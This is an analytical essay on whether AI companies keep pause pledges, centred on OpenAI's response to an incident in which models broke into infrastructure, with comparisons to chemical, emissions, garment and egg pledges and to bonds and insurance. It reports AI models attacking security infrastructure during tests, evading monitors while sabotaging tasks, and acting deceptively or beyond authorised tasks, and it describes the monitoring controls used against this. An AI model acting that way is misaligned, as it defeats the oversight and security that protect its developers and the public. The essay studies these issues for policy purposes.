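| After the Hugging Face incident | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical ability and pauses some work on Astra |
| 18 August | Largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
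| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra |

It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to the promise. On 18 August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, it described the two-week pause more specifically as a response to the Hugging Face incident, meant to harden its training infrastructure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also places the new controls after the incident and the finding about Astra soon afterwards. A company whose models have just broken into its infrastructure has good reason to stop and repair it, whether or not it has published a framework.

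Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping "the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment. OpenAI later described Astra as its most aligned model to date, so either the problem was the pace of progress in general or the company had largely fixed Astra's misalignment by September.

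The threshold most clearly explains the measures of 7 August, which applied specifically to Astra. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cyber research were still waiting to meet the new security requirements, and OpenAI wrote that meeting them had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the company continued some training and testing of Astra throughout.

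Whether OpenAI complied with its own rule depends on when the rule applied. If the finding of 6 August was enough to trigger it, the partial pause satisfied the rule only if a Critical standard already existed. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was implementing stricter controls, which suggests it had at least part of one. If the rule applied only to a confirmed finding, OpenAI did not have to halt until 1 September, and by then it considered its safeguards good enough for release. Both readings are possible, but the first fits the rule's purpose better, because the second would let a developer continue at full speed until it had finished its tests. On the first reading, OpenAI kept the substance of its promise but did not follow the exact wording.

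### Whether OpenAI rewrote its framework during the pause

While work on Astra was on hold, OpenAI announced that it intended to change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress. The timing raised the suspicion that the company was changing the rule to end the pause.

OpenAI's documents suggest that it did not publish a new version of its Preparedness Framework before the release. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote of the change, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". On 1 September, it used the April 2025 wording of the Critical threshold and linked to the announcement of that version when it mentioned the framework. Two days later, it judged Astra under that framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that the company was still "working on a framework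 to codify these practices", meaning structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

So OpenAI didn't weaken the published threshold to get Astra released. But it had said it expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level, and it didn't. "We expect" is weaker than "we will", and the lapse would matter little if OpenAI had written the missing standard elsewhere in advance. Instead, it developed the standard over the summer, when it already had a valuable model to release.

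OpenAI changed its practice. It isolated risky workloads more strictly from one another and from the internet, encrypted stored copies of Astra, and required models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. Previously, it concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

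OpenAI also said that safeguards for a Critical model must keep malicious users from finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and must detect and contain a model that takes harmful action by itself. The post describes the problem reasonably but doesn't specify how well the safeguards must work. An outsider arguing that they fell short would have no fixed standard to cite, only OpenAI's judgement that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

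There was also some doubt about who was left to carry out the old framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. The dispute does not settle anything about Astra, because the decision to release it was not that team's to make.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

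OpenAI published a good deal of evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance that were disguised to get past the model's training, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which it gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

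The company also published unfavourable results. Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's, which makes Astra harder to monitor, and when testers instructed it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so without triggering the internal monitors. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

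Four of the outside firms that took part in the testing looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. But the decision remained with OpenAI's leaders, who determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical is some evidence against Karnofsky's worry about biased judgements. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, found that it solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this to argue that Astra fell short of Critical. Instead, it relied on its own expert-led tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. But OpenAI may have been under little pressure to avoid this finding by then, because the safeguards were ready on 1 September and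 confirming the Critical level no longer threatened to delay the release by much. The company's statement of 7 August, made when it did not yet know how long the work would take, is better evidence that it was willing to accept an inconvenient finding.

Later that month, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

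In one way this decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, because no recent break-in had forced OpenAI to act and the model was close to a planned release. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, so it gave up an improvement to its products but kept its place in the market. Customers also dislike deceptive models, so a company may hold one back for ordinary commercial reasons.

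### Why a short pause was affordable

The keep-or-break condition helps to explain the difference between the two companies if the cost of keeping the promise depends on time. Let S be the cost of the safeguards and c the cost of each week's delay, so that a pause of T weeks costs C = S + cT. Keeping the promise then pays as long as

T ≤ (R + pL + hH − S)/c.

In the invented figures used earlier, in units of $100 million, the loss of reputation R is 8, the share hH of the expected harm is 6, and the legal penalty is close to zero. This example also assumes that the safeguards cost 2 and that a week's delay costs 2, or 4 if a rival is close enough to take customers. A recent security incident might raise hH from 6 to 10 by making the company take the danger to itself more seriously.

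| Situation | Cost per week | Loss from breaking the promise | Longest pause worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable lead | 2 | 14 | 6 weeks |
| Close rival | 4 | 14 | 3 weeks |
| Comfortable lead, recent incident | 2 | 18 | 8 weeks |
| Close rival, recent incident | 4 | 18 | 4 weeks |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it announced the finding. With these figures, it would have kept its promise in every situation except the one with a close rival and no recent incident. A year-long pause would have been too expensive in all four situations.

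OpenAI's position seems to have been favourable. Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra came out ahead in most of OpenAI's own comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI chose those comparisons, so they may be skewed in its favour, but if they are roughly right, a month's delay postponed revenue without losing many customers to a better product. The long-delayed training run was for future versions of Astra, and the delay did not stop OpenAI from preparing the current version for sale.

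The incident probably raised both of the other important terms. It showed OpenAI that a model could damage the company's own systems, which makes h larger because the company bears that harm itself. It also drew attention to OpenAI's safety practices, so a visible breach a few weeks later would have been unusually damaging to its reputation. The announcement of 7 August increased that potential damage, because once the public had been told that Astra might be Critical, everyone knew which rule applied. OpenAI could have kept the finding to itself for a while, and its decision to publish suggests that it intended to act on it, although announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model.

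Anthropic's pause was different because, for the highest levels of security, the company had no way to limit T. No plausible values of R and hH would therefore have made the promise worth keeping. Anthropic also believed that a pause by one company would prevent little harm, which reduces H. By revising the policy before a pause fell due, Anthropic risked less damage to its reputation than if it had broken the policy afterwards. Its legal risk was also small because it addresses the new transparency laws mainly through a separate compliance document.

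The condition fits both outcomes, but this is weak evidence for it, because nobody outside the companies knows the values of its terms. If OpenAI had refused to pause, a high weekly cost could have explained that just as easily. The two promises also differed in several ways, including their wording, the safeguards they demanded and the year in which they were tested, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one difference. The cases do show that a pledge to pause can survive after it becomes expensive, since OpenAI accepted costly delays. They also show that an author's sincerity is not enough to preserve a pledge, since even people who believe that Anthropic meant what it wrote in 2023 cannot rely on it now.

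August 2026 also provided a small test of Karnofsky's third argument. OpenAI paused because of an uncertain finding, and the pause attracted national attention, so a pause can send a public signal even when the evidence is ambiguous. But Anthropic, its closest rival, did not follow. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stated that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios reported that Anthropic, too, had found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's safeguards may have justified its confidence, and its models may have been less dangerous than Astra. Six months earlier, it had also withdrawn the promise that would have obliged it to stop if its safeguards were not ready.

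Neither company has yet faced a long pause while a rival was ahead. OpenAI's next difficult case could come in biology, where the same rule applies at the Critical level. In September 2026 OpenAI was still compiling a list of safeguards to consider for that level. Astra scored below the warning marks on all four relevant tests, but OpenAI described three of those marks as preliminary and hard to set. On the fourth test, predicting how well altered viruses assemble, the model scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600.

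## Corporate pledges in other industries

AI developers have rarely had to keep an expensive safety pledge, so their history provides little evidence about what makes companies keep their promises. Other industries have a longer history of public promises. Chemical manufacturers promised to pollute less, large companies set targets for their greenhouse gas emissions, clothing brands promised safer factories, and food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These promises differed in how easily outsiders could measure compliance, who monitored it, and what anyone could do to a company that broke its promise.

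### Responsible Care

The American public lost trust in the chemical industry during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme made members cleaner.

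Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

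King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using a public register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type that year. The adjustment was needed for a fair comparison because members tended to be larger and to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

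Even after the adjustment, members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and they did not catch up. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2.

The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower progress relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant. But that method relies on companies that joined or left, and few did after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or improved in areas that the register doesn't cover, such as emergency planning. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have reported progress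 that the programme didn't cause.

King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection. Membership gave a company with a poor record the same public standing as a careful one, and after an accident the company could point to the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. The public could then no longer tell good companies from bad ones by how they responded to criticism. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by turning critics' attention to them.

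King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Few companies ran nuclear plants, regulation limited competition between them, and the institute had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. From this contrast, King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders".

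The chemical industry later moved in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Emissions targets for 2020

When a company promises to cut its emissions by a fifth by 2020, outsiders can check whether it did. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) investigated whether anyone checked such promises. It used data from CDP, an organisation that collects climate reports from companies, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

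Of the 1,041 companies with such a target for 2020, 633 (61%) reported that they had met it and 88 (8%) that they had missed it. The other 320 (31%) kept reporting to CDP but stopped reporting on the target without showing that they had met it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finland's national airline, Finnair. By 2020, Finnair's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

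Jiang and colleagues calculated the results of some dropped targets from companies' published emissions and found that 63% would have ended in failure, though some companies may have dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one. If that share held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported it. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the 320 stopped reporting in 2020. In the energy sector, just two companies reported a failure, while about 39% dropped their target without reporting a result.

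Companies that missed a target suffered almost no consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 reported failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that one agency marked down companies that had missed an unambitious target.

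However, companies' environmental ratings and media coverage had improved after they announced the same targets. In terms of the keep-or-break condition, they received the early benefit and then faced a reputational loss R close to zero, so they had a selfish reason to keep the promise only if doing so cost almost nothing. Other companies may have noticed this, as those that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with companies making promises they do not intend to keep.

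Only three of the failures reached the news, and the companies responsible, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. After the failures appeared in headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% relative to what market movements would predict. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, and other news may have moved the shares. But if journalists learn of failures only when companies admit them, only honest companies are penalized. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from companies with failed targets, and only 26 of them acknowledged the failure.

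Pressure had mixed effects. Companies met fewer of their targets in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a carbon price, because more of the targets there disappeared. Perhaps visible failure is more embarrassing in those countries, so companies prefer to say nothing. Companies elsewhere may also claim success too easily. But companies whose emissions received more media attention met their targets more often and dropped them less often.

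### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Global clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that let either side take a dispute to arbitration. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* reports 200 signatories, including H&M, Primark and Adidas. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American retailers set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to take a brand to arbitration.

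IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* describes two main duties for the brands. They had to make their suppliers repair dangerous factories by fixed deadlines and agree on commercial terms that allowed the suppliers to pay for the repairs. Without the second duty, the brands could have demanded expensive repairs and low prices at the same time, then blamed the supplier.

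In 2016 the unions brought claims against two brands, accusing them of neglecting these duties. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, two months before the tribunal was due to hear arguments on whether they had broken the contract. By June both had met the terms of their settlements.

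In one settlement, a brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. IndustriALL reported that the brand would also put $300,000 into a fund for workers. The amount of the other settlement is confidential. The unions expected the two settlements together to secure repairs at more than 200 factories, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018).

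Arbitration therefore produced money for repairs that the unions thought were overdue, but it is less clear how well it deterred other brands. A brand that ends up paying roughly what the repairs would have cost loses little by waiting, apart from its legal fees. If L is about equal to C, the threat of a claim is enough by itself to make a brand comply only when the brand is almost certain to face one. The unions brought two claims against some 200 signatories, though that may have been because the others were complying. The tribunal also kept the names of the two brands secret, so the cases can hardly have damaged their reputations. Because both brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable.

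The new Accord that took effect in May 2018 again provided for arbitration. The brands that signed it had seen that unions would use the clause, so their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than those from 2013, when the clause was untested. A simple comparison with the Alliance is misleading, because a brand that expected to meet its deadlines had less to fear from a binding contract and so had more reason to choose one.

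### Cage-free eggs

Over the past decade, more than 2,750 companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Most of these promises are not backed by a contract. Animal welfare groups press companies to make the promises, then check whether the companies have kept them. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, publishes an annual count.

In its latest worldwide count, from August 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89% the previous year. Sarfas (2025) reported these figures in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* for The Humane League, a member of the coalition. The latest count covers 1,147 companies, fewer than half of those that have made a pledge, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

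The 92% rate is high but needs qualification. The campaigners who compile it have an interest in showing that their campaigns work, and they rely on what companies report. They count companies rather than hens, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a supermarket giant. Pledges fulfilled late also count as fulfilled. Most importantly, the count excludes pledges due in 2025, the deadline most companies set, according to a newsletter from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

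The results of that test are mixed. The Humane League (2026) found that most American food manufacturers with expired deadlines had kept their pledges, including PepsiCo, Hershey and Campbell's, but some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, missed its 2025 deadline (Humane World for Animals, *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*). In June 2026, campaigners escalated a national campaign against Kroger's Harris Teeter chain.

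The clearest failures are in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a statement from campaigners, lists ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By early November 2026, none had confirmed doing so in Asia. The companies' own figures show uneven progress.

| Company | Measure | Western markets | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHG | Hotels in line with the pledge, 2025 | 99.2% (US) | 0% (Greater China) |
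| Marriott | Cage-free share of egg spending at managed hotels, 2025 | 90.8% (US) | 59.1% (Greater China) |
| Unilever | Cage-free share of eggs | 100% (Europe and North America) | 7% (Asia and Oceania, 2023) |

Several of the ten companies have rewritten their promises in ways that resemble the changes to AI safety frameworks. Sodexo extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Kraft Heinz, which had also missed its 2020 emissions target, now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe and says it will "continue to monitor" supply elsewhere. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, but the company has since said it will end its worldwide commitment.

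Laws may explain some of the success in Western markets. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and that the European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012. A company that sells eggs in California would have had to change suppliers with or without a pledge. Still, the number of cage-free hens in the United States reached a record 150.7 million in August 2026, almost 48% of the egg market, according to Vesper, a commodity data company.

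### What went with keeping the promise

| Pledge | Measurable | Who was watching | Consequence of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Barely: practices, not pollution levels | Mostly the members themselves | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| 2020 emissions targets | Yes | Almost nobody | Almost none | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% dropped |
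| Bangladesh Accord | Mostly: fixed repair deadlines | Unions that had signed the contract | Arbitration | Two claims, both settled |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes | Campaigners | Public campaigns, and law in some places | 92% of pledges due by 2024 fulfilled |

Responsible Care's weakness began with its wording, which committed companies to no particular result that they could be shown to have missed. But precise wording did not ensure that companies kept their pledges. The emissions targets were at least as precise as the egg pledges, and outsiders could rarely enforce either in court, yet companies reported meeting only 61% of their emissions targets, while campaigners counted 92% of the egg pledges as fulfilled. The most obvious difference is that campaigners kept a list of food companies, asked them for figures and put pressure on those that fell behind, while a company that dropped an emissions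 target could expect nobody to notice.

Among these four cases, fulfilment is most closely associated with persistent attention from outsiders who can hurt the company. Arbitration may work better, but the Accord's two settlements do not provide a fulfilment rate, so it cannot be ranked against the others. The gap between 61% and 92% does not measure what campaigners achieved, because cage bans also contributed and the egg count includes pledges fulfilled late, whereas Jiang and colleagues assessed targets when they expired. Only King and Lenox compared companies that had made a promise with companies that had not. Without that comparison, a high fulfilment rate may mean only that companies promised what they would have done anyway. The same doubt applies to the scores that researchers have given AI companies for keeping their White House commitments.

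The Asian egg pledges help test the explanation, because the companies and the promise are the same as in the West. Campaigners are watching in Asia too, and more than fifty of them met in Bangkok in October 2026 to press the ten companies. But cage-free eggs are harder to find there, and customers may care less about them. Attention raises R, but a company may still break its promise if C is high enough. An AI developer facing a long pause probably has a high C, more like a hotel group in China than one in the United States.

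Four cases are too few to separate the effects of measurement, attention and enforcement, particularly as the industries differ in many other ways. Companies also choose what to promise. Those with 2020 emissions targets already had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP, so their 61% may overstate what a typical company would achieve. By contrast, dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

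The companies in these cases also had a better idea of the cost when they made their promises. A food company could look up the price of cage-free eggs, and a clothing brand could ask an engineer what it would cost to reinforce a factory. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to pause before anyone knew what the necessary safeguards would cost. Companies with emissions targets for 2020 could estimate the cost, and 39% of them still missed or dropped their targets, so promises with unknown costs will probably be kept less often.

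Delay also does more damage in AI. A food company that stops using caged eggs two years late still spares all the hens that would otherwise have been caged from then on. But if an AI developer adds safeguards two years after releasing a dangerous model, the harm they were meant to prevent may already have happened.

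## Making the developer bear the cost of a broken pledge

When a developer drops a safeguard, most of the expected harm falls on other people, and only the developer's own share, h, affects its profits. A monopolist who leases her machines avoids a similar problem because she still owns the machines that a price cut would devalue. The equivalent for a safety pledge is to make the developer bear the damage it would do by changing course. Such an arrangement can charge the developer when harm occurs, which raises h, or as soon as the developer breaks the pledge. The timing matters most for catastrophes, because a company ruined by one cannot pay afterwards.

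### Hosted models and released weights

Many developers already lease their models in a fairly literal sense, by hosting them on computers they control and charging customers to use them. Releasing a model's weights is closer to giving the model away, because anyone can then download and run it.

A developer that hosts its model can still act if the model turns out to be dangerous. It can withdraw the model, repair it for every user at once or cut off a single customer. In its terms for education customers, Anthropic reserves the right to end access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. The host also has future income to protect, which it would lose if an accident forced it to withdraw the model. Wiley and colleagues cite research showing a similar incentive for a leasing monopolist, which hesitates to start a price war because that would devalue its own machines.

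But this makes the developer bear only the harm that drives customers away. Outsiders who are harmed have no subscription to cancel, and some customers would pay more for a model that refuses fewer requests. Hosting also makes a pledge easy to abandon. A host can relax a filter overnight without outsiders seeing the change, whereas buyers notice a lower price.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, neither current nor later management can recall the copies, so the release commits the company to keeping the model available. It does not commit the company to safety, because users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further, and the company gives up the means of keeping most safety promises about that model.

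Mistral, which releases its weights, defended this approach when it objected to the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking. It told Axios that businesses can build in the controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point about customers, since a bank that has tested a downloaded model can keep that exact version, while a bank using a hosted model relies on the host not to change it. But someone planning an attack can also choose the controls on a downloaded model. There is therefore good reason to mark open weights down in a ranking of how well companies could contain a dangerous model, though the difference matters little for models too weak to do serious harm.

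### Where the money would come from

Hosting alone does not make a developer pay for most of the harm to outsiders. Financial arrangements could, but few yet exist in a form that supports a safety pledge.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | What triggers payment | Who decides | Use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted bond | Independent trustee | Breach of the pledge | Arbitrator or outside evaluator | None known |
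| Insurance | Insurer | A valid claim for harm | Insurer, then courts | Common for ordinary claims, rare for catastrophes |
| Catastrophe bond | Separate legal entity holding investors' money | A defined disaster | Court, or a measurement agreed in advance | Proposed |
| Deferred executive pay | Trustee or employer | Breach, or a serious accident | Board or outside panel | None known for safety pledges |
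| Customer contract | Customer or developer | Failure of a promised safeguard | Customer, then courts | Indemnities exist |

### A billion-dollar bond

A posted bond is money that a developer hands to a trustee and loses if it breaks its pledge. American coal companies post bonds before they start a surface mine and get them back after they restore the land. A developer's bond resembles the buy-back offer that Coase suggested for the monopolist.

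In the invented example, keeping the promise costs the developer $2.4 billion and breaking it costs $1.4 billion, so a bond of slightly more than $1 billion makes the promise worth keeping.

A developer that keeps its word gets the bond back, but it cannot freely invest the money in the meantime. Suppose the bond earns five percentage points a year less than the developer could earn elsewhere. Over three years, that costs 1.5 units. This lowers the value of the binding promise to the developer from 4 to 2.5, which is still better than the −1.5 from making no promise. Posting the bond would remain worthwhile for up to eleven years.

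This assumes that the arbitrator never makes a mistake. Let d be the probability that the arbitrator catches a breach, and e the probability that it wrongly penalises a developer that kept its word. With a bond of F, keeping the promise costs 24 + eF and breaking it costs 14 + dF, so the bond must be at least

F = 10/(d − e).

| Wording of the pledge | Breaches caught | Kept pledges penalised | Bond needed |
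|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly clear | 100% | 0% | $1 billion |
| Precise | 90% | 5% | $1.18 billion |
| Vague | 60% | 40% | $5 billion |

With the vague wording, a developer that kept its promise would still lose $2 billion on average when the promise came due, so even a sincere company would prefer not to make one. xAI's old limit on its models' dishonesty would have made a good trigger because it was a number on a named test, but its current promise to proceed only if the risks are "acceptable" would make a very poor one.

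A longer pause also requires a larger bond. If safeguards cost $200 million and each week's delay costs another $200 million, a $1 billion bond extends the longest pause worth keeping from six weeks to eleven. A year's pause would require a bond of $9.2 billion, or $19.6 billion if a close rival doubled the weekly cost. These weekly costs may be too low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company spread those payments evenly over five years and a pause left a tenth of the computing power idle, it would waste about $300 million a week, before counting any lost customers.

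A developer loses little if its forfeited bond goes to a charity it already funds, and if the money went to rivals, they would have a reason to press weak claims. A research fund that neither the developer nor its rivals control would avoid both problems. The bond agreement also has to fix the wording of the pledge when the bond is posted, or the developer could revise the pledge and recover its money.

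### Insurance can weaken or strengthen a pledge

Insurance by itself makes a pledge less credible. Suppose an insurer would cover five of the six units of harm that fall on the developer in the example. The developer then loses 9 instead of 14 by breaking its promise, and the shortfall grows from 10 to 15. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

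Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines how insurers can reduce harm despite moral hazard. They can make customers pay the first part of every loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect customers, and refuse to cover those that ignore agreed practices. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the answer, but also documents cases in which insurers failed to reduce harm.

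If a policy lapsed when the developer broke its pledge, the developer would again bear all six units, which by itself would only undo the moral hazard. But the lapse could also drive away business customers, who, Trout notes, practically require developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance. If losing those customers cost the developer another $1 billion, the pledge in the example would be worth keeping.

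Insurers would have to be willing to cover the risk. In December 2025 Trout thought that existing policies covered most small AI accidents, but almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers have since become more cautious. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes employees of several insurers, still argues that businesses could buy AI cover worth billions by 2030 if the industry shares data and standards.

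Trout favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The major developers would then insure one another, and each would have a financial reason to check that the others kept their promises. American nuclear operators have such a mutual. Trout would bar developers from using an insurer that they alone own, because a company that insures itself has nobody to inspect it. However, a mutual's members could agree on standards that suit all of them, which would weaken it as an enforcer.

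### Catastrophe bonds put the loss on investors

Despite the name, a catastrophe bond works very differently from a posted bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the entity uses the investors' money to pay for the damage.

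The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk. The coupon would therefore be between 10% (2% + 4 × 2%) and 14% (2% + 6 × 2%). If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could pay for about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The developer loses only its coupon, so the arrangement does little to make a pledge credible unless the coupon depends on safety. AI Frontiers suggests a surcharge based on an independent index of each company's practices. Suppose breaking a pledge raised a developer's coupon from 10% to 14%. On $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, and would take 250 years to pay the missing $1 billion. The cover would have to reach $25 billion for the surcharge to cost $1 billion in a single year.

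It is also hard to choose what should trigger payment. A court can establish who caused a disaster, but it may take years. A measured event, such as a model gaining access to resources above some limit, allows faster payment but may not correspond to actual harm. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when the measured event occurs and releasing it after a court ruling. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less about the danger than developers do, so somebody would still have to audit the companies before anyone could price such a bond.

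### Pay that executives could lose

A company's executives decide whether to keep its pledge, so putting their own money at stake may require a smaller sum than a bond posted by the company. In the example, breaking the promise leaves the company $1 billion better off than keeping it, so an executive who owns 1% of the shares gains $10 million. If a trustee holds more than $10 million of her pay and she would lose it after a breach, she is better off keeping the promise. For ten such executives, the deferred pay would total a little over $100 million, about a tenth of the company's bond.

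The sums are larger for founders, since one with a 10% stake would need more than $100 million at risk. The board could also undo the arrangement by replacing the lost pay with a new award. Companies commonly buy insurance that protects executives' personal assets from lawsuits, so the contract would have to bar insurance for forfeited pay. An executive who could lose a large sum once a model crosses a capability threshold also has a strong incentive to deny that the model has crossed it. Deferred pay therefore works best if someone outside the company makes that decision.

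### Customers who can leave

A developer could write its safeguards into its customers' contracts as a warranty. If it weakened the safeguards, customers could claim a refund or leave without penalty. Such a warranty resembles the monopolist's most-favoured-customer clause.

Developers already accept some financial responsibility in contracts. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's IPO filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Unlike an indemnity, which pays for a loss, a safety warranty would let a customer act before anyone suffered one.

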